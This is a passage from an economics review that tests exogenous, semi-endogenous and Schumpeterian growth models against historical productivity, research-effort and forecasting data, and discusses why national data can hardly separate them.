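Ha and Howitt also fitted the models to data ending in 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995 and forecast the years up to 2000, using the actual research figures. The semi-endogenous forecasts had an average error of 8.51 percent, compared with 4.35 percent for a Schumpeterian model driven by the share of GDP spent on R&D. They did not calculate the constant trend's error in this test, but the R&D share stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 percent from 1957 to 2000, so the Schumpeterian forecasts are probably close to what a constant trend would have given.

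The semi-endogenous model did badly because growth in the number of researchers had been slowing since the 1950s. The model therefore predicted slower productivity growth, but productivity growth rose. The test ended in the middle of the 1996–2004 productivity boom, though, and growth slowed soon afterwards. The model was clearly wrong about the timing, but it might have fit better in a test that ended in 2019.

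### The record of the constant trend

Jones imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a constant growth rate to US income per person since 1880 and extends it to 1987. The forecast would have been about 5 percent too high, an error of less than 0.1 percentage points in the annual growth rate. To do as well with a semi-endogenous model, the economist would have needed a good forecast of research spending through a depression, a world war and the space race.

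This record depends partly on the choice of country. Jones ran similar tests on fourteen other rich countries, and in six of them growth was significantly faster in 1950–1987 than in 1900–1929. In the United Kingdom it was 1.6 points faster, so a line drawn from 1950 at the earlier rate would have been about 45 percent too low by 1987. Recovery from the war explains some of these cases, but an economist in 1929 could not have known which countries to leave out.

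Forecasts that assume a constant trend have also failed more recently. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, extrapolating a trend is still the most common way to forecast productivity. The UK's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, assumed that long-run growth would match the trend up to 2007, which was just over 2 percent a year. Its forecasts do little to support the method, because another set of forecasts, up to five years ahead, had errors more than 75 percent smaller on average.

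### What the extra parameters buy

On a balanced growth path, both models produce the same straight line for the logarithm of income. The semi-endogenous model's additional parameters are useful only for questions about growth off that path, such as why growth was once slower.

Extending a constant trend of 1.81 percent a year backward from 1880 puts US income per person in 1700 at about a twenty-fifth of its 1880 level, which is too little to live on. An exogenous growth model can include a slower growth rate for earlier centuries and a date for the change, but every further era adds two more parameters. Hansen and Prescott's model needs no fixed date, but only because they assumed that factory technology was already improving quickly before anyone used it.

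The semi-endogenous model explains slow early growth by the small number of people looking for ideas, in principle with the same λ and φ throughout. In practice its supporters have changed parameters too, as Jones did with the research elasticity and the share of innovators in his simulation of the Industrial Revolution, so neither model is simple over several thousand years. The semi-endogenous model is still easier to refute, because it implies that growth should rise with population under Malthusian conditions and fall when research stops expanding, whereas an exogenous model is compatible with any past growth rate once the modeller has entered it.

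Suppose research effort had stayed at its 1929 level, when TFP was growing 1.3 percent a year. In the exogenous model, income in 1987 would have been the same as it actually was. In the semi-endogenous model with λ = 1 and an elasticity of 0.32, TFP would have risen 48 percent by 1987 instead of 113 percent, leaving income per person about 40 percent lower. Both models can fit the actual income figures, and we can't tell from those figures which answer is right, because research effort never stopped growing.

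### Growth by constant amounts

Philippon argued that TFP rises each year by a constant *amount*, not by a constant percentage as the usual exogenous model assumes. If US TFP is set at 1 in 1947, it rises by about 0.0245 a year. That was growth of 2.45 percent in 1947, but by the late 1980s TFP had doubled, so the same increase was growth of only about 1.2 percent. His model therefore predicts the productivity slowdown that has puzzled economists.

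Philippon mainly used TFP estimates for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, by Antonin Bergeaud, Gilbert Cette and Rémy Lecat, and checked the US results against a separate series for American business. A straight line fitted to US TFP for 1947–1983 forecast the values up to 2019 well, while an exponential curve fitted to the same years was much too high. On Philippon's line, TFP rises from 1 in 1947 to 1.88 in 1983 and 2.76 in 2019. Growth at a constant percentage rate through the same 1947 and 1983 points gives 3.54 in 2019, which is 28 percent higher.

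He then made rolling forecasts, using only the data available at each date. For the United States over the whole period, forecasts that assumed TFP grows by a constant amount had a typical ten-year error of 8.6 percent of average TFP, compared with 10.7 percent for forecasts that assumed a constant percentage. At twenty years, the errors were 14.5 and 20.9 percent. The constant-amount forecasts were more accurate at ten years in all 23 countries.

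Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, repeated the comparison with data to 2022. (This is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not Charles Jones.) They gave growth by constant amounts a prior probability of 10 percent, and by the end of the US data the probability was close to 100 percent. The result held when they allowed each model the same number of changes in its trend. The Chinese data were ambiguous, and the US data before 1960 could not separate the models. They also concede that they could not reject models in which TFP curves upward less strongly than an exponential. A semi-endogenous model with slowing research is one such model.

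The straight line needs a break at about 1933, however. With US TFP set at 1 in 1890, Philippon finds that it rose by 0.017 a year before the break and by 0.057 a year after it. Extending the first line to 2019 would have predicted a TFP of 3.2, but the actual figure was around 8. A constant percentage rate with the same early average would have predicted 5.4. Constant percentages therefore forecast better across the break, although constant amounts forecast better within the period since the 1930s.

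Philippon finds earlier breaks in British income around 1650 and 1830, and suggests that technologies such as electricity occasionally raise the yearly increase in proportion to the level already reached. Growth would then be linear for a century but accelerate over several centuries. This description is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the breaks happened when they did.

Some other results fit constant increases less well. Without the contribution of education, US increases have shrunk slightly since 1947, though not by a statistically significant amount. In the euro area and Japan, the yearly increase fell by more than half after 1990, so growth there slowed even in absolute terms. Lange, Pütz and Kopp (2016), in *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?*, also doubt exponential growth, based on income per person in 18 rich countries from 1960 to 2013. Philippon's claim is only about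 TFP, and in his model income per person still rises by larger amounts each year because people keep adding capital.

The finding undermines the assumption of a constant percentage growth rate, but not the exogenous approach itself. An exogenous model can instead assume growth by a constant amount each year, which is also set outside the model and needs just as few parameters. Under that assumption, percentage growth falls toward zero in the long run instead of staying constant.

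For semi-endogenous models, the finding restricts φ. Callum Jones and colleagues conclude that φ is close to zero, but that follows only if research effort is constant or has no effect. With φ = 0 and λ = 1, the 23-fold rise in US research since the 1930s would have made the yearly increase in TFP 23 times as large. For the increase to stay constant, the growth of research has to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas:

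λ × g_X + φ × g_A = 0

If λ = 1, research grows 4.3 percent a year and TFP grows 1.65 percent, then φ has to be −2.6. This gives a research elasticity of 0.28, close to the 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues. Philippon acknowledges the problem of growing research and mentions two possible solutions. The extra researchers could be spread over more products, or returns to research could diminish very steeply.

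The semi-endogenous model is compatible with TFP growing by constant amounts, at nearly the same parameters, provided that the growth of research slows along with TFP growth. Constant amounts are harder to reconcile with models in which φ is 1. Philippon points out that if the American productivity boom of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier, TFP today would be 58 percent higher under exponential growth and about 10 percent higher with constant amounts. He finds the lower figure much more believable.

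### Forecasts to 2100 without transformative AI

Davidson reviewed projections of world output to 2100 and found that most, including those behind climate forecasts, are based on models in which technology improves at a constant percentage rate. Population, usually taken from United Nations projections, determines the number of workers in these models but has no effect on technology. In a survey that Davidson cites, economists expected world income per person to grow 2.1 percent a year to 2100 on average, roughly the past trend.

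Semi-endogenous models give lower forecasts because population growth is falling. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *U.S. Population Growth Is Slowing Down* cites Census Bureau projections that US population growth will drop from 0.5 percent in 2025 to 0.1 percent in 2055. Axios' *Census projects U.S. population bust by 2080* (2023) reports an earlier Census projection that the population will peak at nearly 370 million in 2080. The United Nations expects a larger population, 421 million in 2100, mainly because it assumes more immigration.

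Elsewhere the decline is steeper. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (2026) cites UN projections that China will lose 55 percent of its population by 2100 and South Korea 57 percent. The combined population of the United States, Western Europe, China and South Korea would fall by 37 percent. For research there to grow even 1 percent a year until 2100, the share of the population doing it would have to more than triple. For 3 percent a year, it would have to rise about fifteenfold, unless countries such as India supply the researchers.

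The table shows what each model implies if TFP is growing 1 percent a year in 2025. The semi-endogenous rows use λ = 1 and an elasticity of 0.32, and the income figures use a capital share of one third.

| Model | TFP growth in 2040 | In 2060 | In 2100 | Income per person in 2100 (2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exogenous, constant percentage | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% | 3.1 |
| Exogenous, constant amount | 0.87% | 0.74% | 0.57% | 2.3 |
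| Semi-endogenous, research grows 3% a year | 0.99% | 0.98% | 0.97% | 3.0 |
| Semi-endogenous, research grows 1% a year | 0.77% | 0.62% | 0.47% | 2.1 |
| Semi-endogenous, research stops growing | 0.68% | 0.48% | 0.30% | 1.8 |

Published forecasts vary just as widely. *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models* (Kruse-Andersen 2023) predicts that the US slowdown will continue for decades, and an earlier version put long-run growth in output per worker between zero and 1.1 percent a year. *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* (Gordon 2014) also forecasts a slowdown, to 0.9 percent a year in output per person for the 25 to 40 years after 2007. It attributes this mainly to four "headwinds", including demographic changes that reduce hours worked per person, rather than to a shortage of researchers. A slowdown alone would therefore not be evidence for the semi-endogenous model, since Gordon and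 Philippon also predict one.

By 2040, data on TFP alone are unlikely to decide the matter. Average growth over 2025–2040 would be 1 percent with a constant percentage rate and about 0.87 percent in the semi-endogenous model with research growing 1 percent a year. Since the Second World War, yearly TFP growth has had a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so a fifteen-year average is uncertain by about 0.4 points. Only extreme results would be informative:

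- If research growth had fallen to 1 percent and TFP growth still averaged more than about 1.6 percent, that would count strongly against the semi-endogenous model.
- An average below about 0.2 percent would count against a constant 1 percent trend, whatever had happened to research.
- If research kept growing 3 percent a year, the semi-endogenous model and the constant percentage rate would predict nearly the same thing, and even perfect data could not separate them.

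At this level of noise, and with research growing 1 percent a year, the two forecasts would not differ by two standard deviations until about 2100. AI will probably spoil the test long before then, because counts of human researchers will understate research effort if AI does more of the research.

### Scores by period

| Period | Exogenous models | Semi-endogenous models | Better account |
|---|---|---|---|
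| Before 1700 | Need a separate, much lower growth rate; no role for population | Predict accelerating growth for some parameters; population data too poor to confirm it | Semi-endogenous, narrowly, because larger isolated regions advanced further |
| Industrial Revolution, 1700–1870 | Produce a take-off if the modeller assumes fast factory technology | Produce a take-off with an elasticity far above modern estimates | Neither |
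| End of the acceleration, from about 1870 | Assume a constant rate from then on | Predict it once higher output stops raising population | Semi-endogenous, though the timing depends on whose population counts |
| US income per person since 1870 | Fit closely with one growth rate; 5 percent error after 58 years | Fit about as well, with research data and more parameters | Exogenous for forecasting; semi-endogenous for explaining why far more research did not speed up growth |
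| US TFP since 1947 | Constant percentage too high; constant amount forecasts well | Predict a slowdown, but too early in tests ending in 2000 | Exogenous with constant amounts, on forecasts so far |

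## Testing the models against fully endogenous rivals with national data

Schumpeterian models, like semi-endogenous ones but unlike exogenous ones, treat research as the cause of better technology. In Schumpeterian models, steady growth requires only a constant research intensity, whereas in semi-endogenous models it requires an ever larger research effort. Economists have tested this difference on national statistics since the early 2000s. The earlier tests mostly favoured Schumpeterian models, but two recent ones favour semi-endogenous models, so forecasters need to know why the results changed.

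### How the test works

Economists first collect annual figures for technology A, research effort X and the size of the economy Q. They usually measure technology by TFP, research effort by the number of researchers or by spending on research and development, and size by employment or output. Size stands in for the number of product lines, which is hard to count. With Q in place of the workforce, the general idea production function in logarithms is

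ln g_A = constant + λ × [ln X − κ × ln Q − ((1−φ)/λ) × ln A]

If TFP growth varies around a constant average, the expression in square brackets must also stay near a constant level, even though X, Q and A all rise. In a semi-endogenous model κ is 0, so the size of the economy drops out and growth in research has to offset growth in technology. In a Schumpeterian model κ and φ are both 1, so technology drops out and leaves ln X − ln Q, the logarithm of research intensity.

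The next step is to test each series for drift. A series drifts (has a unit root) if a shock moves it permanently, and it is stable (stationary) if it tends to return to a normal level. This matters because two unrelated series that drift upward for decades can look strongly correlated.

Finally, economists test which of the drifting series are cointegrated. If the research elasticity is 0.32 and the number of researchers rises 10 percent, TFP should eventually be about 3 percent higher. It may be above or below that level for years, but the gap should tend to close. If such gaps never tend to close, technology and research have no long-run relationship.

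Herzer works out which combinations of results are decisive:

| | Technology tied to research effort | No such tie |
|---|---|---|
| **Research intensity stable** | Semi-endogenous model, on a balanced growth path | Schumpeterian model |
| **Research intensity drifts** | Semi-endogenous model, while the share of researchers is changing | Neither model |

Therefore, a stable research intensity alone doesn't favour the Schumpeterian model. In a hybrid model, a single relation links technology, research and the size of the economy.

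When data are scarce, the procedure favors the Schumpeterian model. Cointegration tests assume that there is no tie unless the data clearly contradict this, so a short or noisy series usually produces the "no tie" result consistent with that model. In the semi-endogenous model with λ = 1 and an elasticity of 0.32, a gap from the long-run relationship closes by only about 3 percent a year when TFP grows 1 percent a year. Fifty years of data cover little more than two half-lives, so a real tie is easy to miss.

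### Six studies and their results

Ha and Howitt ran these tests on American data, and their forecasting tests also favoured the Schumpeterian model. Jakob Madsen tested a large group of rich countries in 2008. Ang and Madsen (2009) tested fast-growing Asian economies in *Can Second-Generation Endogenous Growth Models Explain The Productivity Trends and Knowledge Production*. Barcenilla-Visús, López-Pueyo and Sanaú-Villarroya (2014) used data on separate manufacturing sectors in *Semi-endogenous versus fully endogenous growth theory*. Herzer and Kruse-Andersen ran the two recent tests.

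| Study | Data | Technology tied to research effort? | Research intensity stable? | Model favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and Howitt | United States, 1950–2000 | No, by any of three measures of research | Yes, by all seven measures | Schumpeterian |
| Madsen (2008) | 21 rich countries from 1965 and 14 from 1900, all to 2004 | Weak evidence | Research and economic size tied, but often not one for one | Schumpeterian |
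| Ang and Madsen | China, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan, 1953–2006 | Little evidence | Yes, in 16 of 20 tests | Schumpeterian |
| Barcenilla-Visús and colleagues | Ten manufacturing sectors in six rich countries, 1979–2001 | Yes, but the sign depends on the measure | No | Disputed |
| Herzer | United States, 1981–2014, and 19 other OECD countries | Yes | No | Semi-endogenous |
| Kruse-Andersen | United States, 1953–2018 | Yes, in a relation that includes employment | Need not be | Semi-endogenous or other models that are not fully endogenous |

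Ha and Howitt's main argument, which doesn't need a statistical test, is that the growth rate of the number of researchers fell by more than two-thirds between the early 1950s and 2000, while American TFP growth had no significant trend. The same mismatch made the semi-endogenous forecasts inaccurate.

Their evidence that research intensity was stable is less convincing. In their data, five of the seven measures have a statistically significant upward trend. Spending on research as a share of output, the measure they used for forecasts, is one of the two without such a trend. A series that starts low and climbs toward a plateau can still pass the test for stability, because the climb counts as a return to normal. But if research intensity rose to a higher plateau, a Schumpeterian model predicts that growth would have sped up, and it did not.

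The results also depend on what counts as research. When Ha and Howitt left out military and space research, every measure of research intensity rose significantly, and the growth of the remaining research workforce no longer had a significant downward trend. They acknowledge that these trends fit the semi-endogenous model better, but they found no link between civilian research and technology, and research intensity still passed the stability test when measured by spending, though not when measured by researchers. They preferred to keep military research, partly because it contributed so much to the computer and aircraft industries. That is a sensible reason, but military research made up more than half of the total in some years, so including it has a large effect on the trends.

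Both models describe how the technological frontier moves, but the countries Ang and Madsen studied were adopting technology that already existed elsewhere between 1953 and 2006, so their data test something slightly different. Ang and Madsen recognised this and added each country's distance from the frontier to some regressions, where research intensity still had a positive effect on productivity growth. Their result may still reflect faster catch-up in countries that do more research, which would not imply that a constant research share keeps the frontier moving at a constant rate.

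Sector data are closer to what Schumpeterian theory describes, because researchers in the theory work on separate product lines. Barcenilla-Visús and colleagues found that a sector with 1 percent more research spending had 0.15 percent higher TFP in the long run, and they reported "great support" for semi-endogenous theory. When they divided research spending by TFP, to allow for research becoming more complex, the estimate fell to −0.07. One possible reason is that TFP then appears on both sides of the equation, so any error in measuring it pushes the estimate down.

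Their results also count against the Schumpeterian model, because higher research intensity went with *slower* TFP growth in the regressions that allow for permanent differences between sectors. Herzer counts the study as consistent with neither model nor the hybrid, because several of the estimated relations have the wrong sign.

### Herzer's count of earlier tests

Herzer reviewed 17 studies that tested the two theories against each other, including the first four in the table above:

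| Result | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Favours Schumpeterian models | 9 |
| Favours a hybrid model | 3 |
| Fits none of the three models | 3 |
| Counts against semi-endogenous models, without supporting Schumpeterian ones | 1 |
| Favours semi-endogenous models | 1 |

AI forecasters cite Herzer and Kruse-Andersen as support for semi-endogenous models without giving this count, so readers who see only those two citations would think the evidence is much more one-sided than it is.

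However, the count exaggerates the Schumpeterian lead because the nine studies are not all independent. Madsen wrote or co-wrote five of them, often with similar methods and overlapping data. Howitt and Peretto, who helped develop the Schumpeterian models, each co-wrote one of the others. This doesn't make the results wrong, but only two of the nine studies come from researchers outside this group.

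The question that matters most for long-run forecasts is whether a constant research share can sustain growth by itself. On that question, the three hybrid results are closer to the semi-endogenous side, which makes the count nine to four in its favor. But a count gives a careless study the same weight as a careful one, and Herzer argues that all 17 studies have at least one serious fault.

### Patents as a measure of ideas

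Most of the studies measure new ideas by patents. Herzer calculates that the American stock of patent applications grew 2.8 percent a year from 1980 to 2014. If that stock measured technology, output per worker should have grown about 4.3 percent a year, but it grew 1.6 percent. Patents have multiplied faster than useful ideas, at least since the 1980s.

Patent data also tend to produce a φ close to 1, which is the Schumpeterian value. Ang and Madsen regressed new patents on the stock of patents and estimated values of φ between 0.99 and 1.02. They built the stock by adding up past patents and subtracting 15 percent of the total each year. If patenting grows at a steady rate, a stock built this way stays at the same multiple of the yearly flow. A 1 percent larger stock then comes with 1 percent more new patents, even if each patent adds less and less to productivity.

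A φ slightly below 1 for patents can also correspond to a much lower φ for technology. Abdih and Joutz (2006), in *Relating the Knowledge Production Function to Total Factor Productivity*, estimated two separate long-run relations for the United States, one in which existing knowledge strongly helps produce new knowledge and one linking the stock of knowledge to TFP. Suppose that φ is 0.97 for patents and that 1 percent more patents raise TFP by only 0.1 percent. The gap between φ and 1 is then ten times as large for TFP, so φ is 0.7. Herzer cites a 2018 survey of published estimates in which the average φ for patents is slightly below 1, so this conversion could determine which model the patent evidence supports.

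### Gaps in the research data and the wrong price index

Annual data on the number of researchers are partly estimated. For the United States, Herzer found that the historical counts were missing for eleven years between 1955 and 1982. For the other four countries before 1965, Ha and Howitt assumed that each had the same number of researchers relative to the United States in 1950 as in 1965, and drew a smooth line between the known values. The gaps are wider in Asia, where Ang and Madsen had no research data for China in 24 of their 54 years, and none for Singapore or Taiwan before 1971.

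Filling gaps in the data with smooth lines is harmless if the true figures stay close to those lines. If the figures stray for long periods, the error drifts too and can hide a real relationship between research and technology. This mostly biases the test against semi-endogenous models, because they are the ones that require that relationship.

Spending data have fewer gaps but must be adjusted with a price index, and no long index of research costs exists. Barcenilla-Visús and colleagues used manufacturing producer prices, while Ang and Madsen averaged general prices with hourly earnings. An ordinary price index overstates the growth of research effort. It can also make research seem to speed up or slow down when wages have only changed relative to prices.

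Herzer's own favourable result depends on counting researchers. Herzer found support for neither theory when using research spending adjusted by the general price index for the economy, though this finding appears only in the conclusion, without a table. Counting researchers avoids the price problem and is probably the better measure, but it ignores equipment and differences in ability.

### A threefold rise that passes as stable

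The share of American workers who do research about tripled between 1950 and 1993, which works out at 2.6 percent growth a year for 43 years. Herzer ran a standard test for drift on this series. With z for the logarithm of the share and Δz for its yearly change, the test estimates

Δz(t) = c + ρ × z(t−1) + γ₁ × Δz(t−1) + … + γₖ × Δz(t−k) + error

If ρ is zero, the share drifts, because its level has no effect on how it changes next. If ρ is clearly negative, the share is stable, because it tends to fall when high and rise when low.

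The remaining terms, called lags, allow for momentum. Research budgets tend to grow for several years in a row, and years of fast hiring often follow one another. If the equation has too few lags to capture this, the test can wrongly count the end of a boom as a return to a normal level. Filling gaps in the data with smooth lines probably makes the problem worse, since it gives consecutive years exactly the same growth rate.

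Two common rules for choosing the number of lags select one lag for this series, and with one lag the test classifies the share as stable. A third rule, which starts with many lags and drops those that add nothing, selects four, and with four lags the test classifies the share as drifting. A researcher who used the first result would report support for the Schumpeterian model.

Ha and Howitt chose their lags by the same kind of rule that gives one lag here, so the criticism applies directly to their finding that research intensity is stable. It applies less clearly to Ang and Madsen, who allowed up to six lags.

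The Schumpeterian model fails on this measure with either value of λ from the test. If the share of researchers triples, the model predicts that growth will be multiplied by 3^λ, so growth would triple with λ = 1 and rise by 73 percent with λ = 0.5. TFP growth did neither. A defender can reasonably reply that research should be measured by spending, whose share of output changed much less. But the model's success then depends on that choice, just as Herzer's result depends on measuring research by people.

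Herzer also criticises regressions that relate TFP growth to the growth of research without including their levels, the same fault as in the British study. Madsen's 2008 study and the one by Ang and Madsen both contain such regressions. But apart from the lag example, Herzer did not rerun the earlier studies with the faults corrected. The review therefore gives good reasons to doubt the nine Schumpeterian results but doesn't show how many would change.

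### Herzer's tests by the same standard

For the United States, Herzer used TFP and a complete series of researcher numbers. The number of researchers was related to TFP but not to employment, as the semi-endogenous model predicts. The estimated research elasticity is 0.37, close to the 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues. This agreement is encouraging because Herzer counted researchers while Bloom and colleagues used spending, though both estimates rely on the same US growth record.

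But Herzer had only 34 annual observations, fewer than Ha and Howitt, to detect a relation that can take decades to appear. Data without gaps begin in 1981, so the sample omits the 1950s and 1960s, when American research effort grew fastest. Herzer's margin of error of about 0.01 for the elasticity also assumes that the relation has the form used in the estimate. Ha and Howitt estimated an elasticity of 0.26 between American technology and the number of researchers in five countries. In the units used here, which measure technology by TFP, that is 0.18, half of Herzer's figure. The two estimates cover different years and countries, and these differences matter far more than the statistical error within either estimate.

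Herzer's tests on American data also include a constant but not a steady trend. Suppose that TFP rises along a fixed trend, as in an exogenous model, and that the number of researchers rises along another for unrelated reasons. A test without a trend term will often classify both series as drifting and then detect a long-run relationship between them. The estimated elasticity would be just the ratio of their growth rates. Ha and Howitt's tests also omit a trend, so neither study is a good test against an exogenous model.

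The results for the 19 other countries are better protected against this problem. Herzer subtracted the average across countries in each year, which removes any trend they all share. Countries whose research grew faster than average still tended to have faster TFP growth. But the group includes South Korea, Turkey, Latvia and other countries that were catching up, and a country that grows richer for any reason can both adopt better technology and hire more researchers. The elasticity is also only about 0.16, less than half of the American estimate. Herzer criticises other studies for using too few lags, but included none in one of the cointegration tests for these countries because the series were too short.

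#### The estimate of φ

Herzer reports a φ of 0.66 and a λ of 0.13 for the United States. If λ is 1, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a φ of about −2, so the two estimates of φ have opposite signs. The difference in λ matters just as much for forecasting. A tenfold increase in research would immediately make discovery ten times faster if λ is 1, but 35 percent faster if λ is 0.13.

Herzer's φ and λ are probably not usable, however. They come from the speed at which TFP returns to its long-run relation with research. Herzer estimates that about 34 percent of any gap closes within a year, and takes this number to be 1−φ. In the idea production function, a small gap closes at a yearly rate of

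(1−φ) × g_A

because the gap changes the growth rate by a certain *proportion*, and the growth rate itself is only about 1 percent a year. Herzer's equation leaves out this factor because it uses the growth rate of technology where the theory has the logarithm of the growth rate.

The omission greatly changes the result. If TFP grows 1 percent a year, a gap that closes by 34 percent a year implies a 1−φ of 34 and a λ of about 13, but λ cannot exceed 1 in the model. If φ were 0.66, half of a gap would take about 200 years to close. Herzer's estimate implies that it takes less than two years, which looks more like TFP recovering after a recession than like researchers finding ideas.

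The same shortcut affects the other side of the debate. Herzer reports that Madsen's 2008 estimates of λ are typically below 0.04. These low estimates do not necessarily mean that research intensity has almost no effect on growth, because a coefficient of 0.02 in that regression corresponds to a λ of 1 when TFP grows 2 percent a year. The long-run elasticity of 0.37 does not depend on the shortcut, so a forecaster can discard Herzer's φ and λ and still use their ratio.

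### Longer data and a later slowdown

Kruse-Andersen's test covers 66 years, almost twice as many as Herzer's. It uses a long-run relation among productivity, research intensity and employment, derived from a general model that contains the competing theories as special cases. Because research intensity and employment enter the relation separately, a long rise in research intensity doesn't count against the semi-endogenous model.

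The results count against fully endogenous models. In the 2017 version, with data to 2014, Kruse-Andersen concluded in favour of the semi-endogenous model. The published version, with data to 2018, is more cautious and finds support for "other varieties including the semi-endogenous". A forecaster can therefore cite the published version as evidence against the Schumpeterian model, but not as proof that the semi-endogenous model is the only one consistent with the data. The published version also finds that innovations become harder to achieve as technology advances. If this means φ is negative, as in Jones's comparison with a fished-out pond, the finding agrees with Bloom and colleagues and contradicts Herzer's estimate of 0.66.

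The newer tests use later data as well as different methods. In all nine studies that favour Schumpeterian models, the data end by 2010, and in eight they end by 2007. Ha and Howitt's data stop during the productivity boom, while Herzer and Kruse-Andersen could include the long slowdown that followed. With those years in the sample, slower growth in research comes before slower growth in technology, as a semi-endogenous model predicts.

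The slowdown is evidence for the semi-endogenous model, but it is only one episode, and it came faster than the model implies. If the end of the computer boom caused much of it, the newer tests would favour the semi-endogenous model partly by luck, just as the boom had helped the Schumpeterian model in earlier tests. Running Ha and Howitt's tests on data to 2018, and Kruse-Andersen's on data to 2000, would show how much of the reversal in results comes from better methods and how much from the extra years.

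## What aggregate data cannot tell apart and which other data help

Better statistics would settle some of the disagreements between the national tests, such as those over gaps in researcher counts and the choice of price index. Other obstacles would remain even with a perfect record of every researcher and every gain in technology since 1870.

### Steady growth fits every model

Suppose technology improves by 1.3 percent a year for reasons that have nothing to do with research, as in an exogenous model. The number of researchers grows 4 percent a year because a richer country can afford more of them. With t for the year,

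ln A = a + 0.013 × t

ln X = b + 0.04 × t

Solving the second equation for t and putting the result into the first gives

ln A = constant + 0.325 × ln X

Regressing technology on research effort in this economy gives a perfect fit and an elasticity of 0.325, almost exactly the 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues. Yet technology would still improve at 1.3 percent a year if every researcher quit. A longer series would not reveal this, because it only repeats the same ratio of growth rates. Adding a time trend would not reveal it either, because research effort is itself a trend and the regression cannot separate the two effects.

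The same problem affects the choice between semi-endogenous and Schumpeterian models. Herzer shows that both are consistent with constant growth and constant research intensity. Tests for a long-run relationship between technology and research can't separate them in that case, because if two series both grow at constant rates, one is proportional to some power of the other. Researchers can tell the models apart only when a variable departs from its trend, for example when research intensity rises for decades and growth doesn't.

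Actual US data are only a little more informative than the artificial example. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) surveyed methods for estimating λ and φ and tried them on the US data from Bloom and colleagues. Two of the three also wrote the report on explosive growth whose historical claims are at issue here. In the US data, TFP and the number of researchers have a correlation of 0.974. A correlation of ρ between two explanatory variables shrinks the useful sample for separating their effects to roughly 1−ρ² of its size. For that purpose, the 67 yearly observations from 1948 to 2014 give about as much information as three uncorrelated ones.

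Erdil and colleagues then fitted the idea production function with random shocks to technology. Their best estimates are 1.33 for λ (standard error more than 0.8) and 5.4 for 1−φ (standard error 2.5). They estimate the research elasticity at about 0.25 (standard error 0.06), but only after excluding the simulated samples in which λ is negative. They could not reject a λ of zero (p = 0.13), which would mean that research has no effect on technology. They conclude that anyone who thinks more researchers drove US productivity growth "must believe it for independent reasons".

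The test has so little independent information that it would often miss a real effect. Failing to reject a λ of zero is therefore not evidence that research is useless, and a λ of 1 also fits the data comfortably. But a λ of zero is not far-fetched. If φ is also zero, it gives Philippon's constant yearly increase in TFP, which has forecast well since the Second World War.

The longer historical record might provide independent evidence about λ, but neither the population figures from before 1700 nor a single demographic transition gives a usable estimate of it.

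### How slowly growth returns to its path

Long-run trends give only the ratio λ/(1−φ). To find φ by itself, one has to watch what happens after a disturbance.

The growth rate of technology is g = δ × X^λ / A^(1−φ). Taking logarithms and then the change over time gives

(dg/dt) / g = λ × g_X − (1−φ) × g

Growth stops changing when the right side is zero, which happens at the long-run rate g* = λ × g_X / (1−φ). Replacing λ × g_X with (1−φ) × g* gives

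dg/dt = (1−φ) × g × (g* − g)

When g is close to g*, the gap between them shrinks at a rate of about (1−φ) × g* per year, so it halves in about 0.69 / [(1−φ) × g*] years. For a given g*, the speed of return depends only on φ, because λ does not appear in the rate.

If long-run growth is 1.3 percent and 1−φ is 3.1, as Bloom and colleagues estimate, the gap between actual growth and its long-run rate has a half-life of 17 years. If 1−φ is 0.34, the value Herzer reports, the half-life is 157 years. A century of data may be enough to recognise the first economy as semi-endogenous, but over that period the second looks almost the same as one in which φ is exactly 1.

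The table shows how similarly three economies respond when research effort suddenly rises 50 percent above its previous path and stays that far above it. Two are semi-endogenous, both with a research elasticity of about 0.32, and the third is Schumpeterian. All three were growing 1.3 percent a year before the change.

| Economy | TFP growth just after the change | After 50 years | After 100 years | Total gain in TFP after 100 years |
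|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-endogenous, 1−φ = 3.1, λ = 1 | 1.95% | 1.36% | 1.31% | 14% |
| Semi-endogenous, 1−φ = 0.34, λ = 0.11 | 1.36% | 1.35% | 1.34% | 5% |
| Schumpeterian, φ = 1, λ = 0.11 | 1.36% | 1.36% | 1.36% | 6% |

After a hundred years, the TFP levels of the last two economies differ by about 1 percent. Yearly shocks to TFP growth are typically about 1.5 percentage points. If these shocks are independent and change the level of TFP permanently, they alone make that level uncertain by about 15 percent after a century. No statistical test could reliably detect the 1 percent difference, even though only one of the economies eventually returns to its old growth rate.

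A very low λ would also make the estimated elasticity unreliable. Erdil and colleagues show that dividing the growth of technology by the growth of research gives a good estimate when research rises steadily and λ is fairly large. The estimate can mislead when λ is small, because the economy may then spend the whole sample far from its long-run path. With λ = 0.1, the formula and growth rates from Bloom and colleagues give a 1−φ of about 0.75 and an elasticity of 0.13, less than half the usual figure of 0.32, provided that the idea production function accounts for the whole slowdown in TFP growth. The usual figure is therefore reliable only if there are other grounds for thinking that λ isn't tiny.

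Published estimates disagree, which isn't surprising given these difficulties. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects earlier estimates, which range from 0.02 to 1.44 for φ and from 0.10 to 0.85 for the exponent on research effort. Most of the range in φ comes from a single study of OECD countries by Michael Porter and Scott Stern, whose estimates run from 0.02 to 1.19 depending on how they set up the regression. The same dataset is therefore compatible with both strongly diminishing returns and runaway growth.

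The half-life formula also assumes that growth returns smoothly to its long-run rate after a disturbance. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* describes how this can fail when φ is very negative and old knowledge becomes obsolete. If the stock of knowledge rises above its long-run path, new ideas become so hard to find that they no longer replace what is lost. The stock then falls below the path, ideas become easy to find again, and the stock rises back above it. The paper uses its parameter values as a stress test, not to describe any actual economy, so the cycles are a theoretical possibility. Still, an economist could not infer φ with certainty from how quickly growth swung back.

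### Twenty countries, one history

Adding more countries helps less to the extent that they share ideas, because the TFP series of twenty rich countries are then twenty imperfect measurements of one underlying series. The remaining differences between countries mainly reflect how quickly each one adopts what the others have found, and that depends on schools, trade and government at least as much as on local research.

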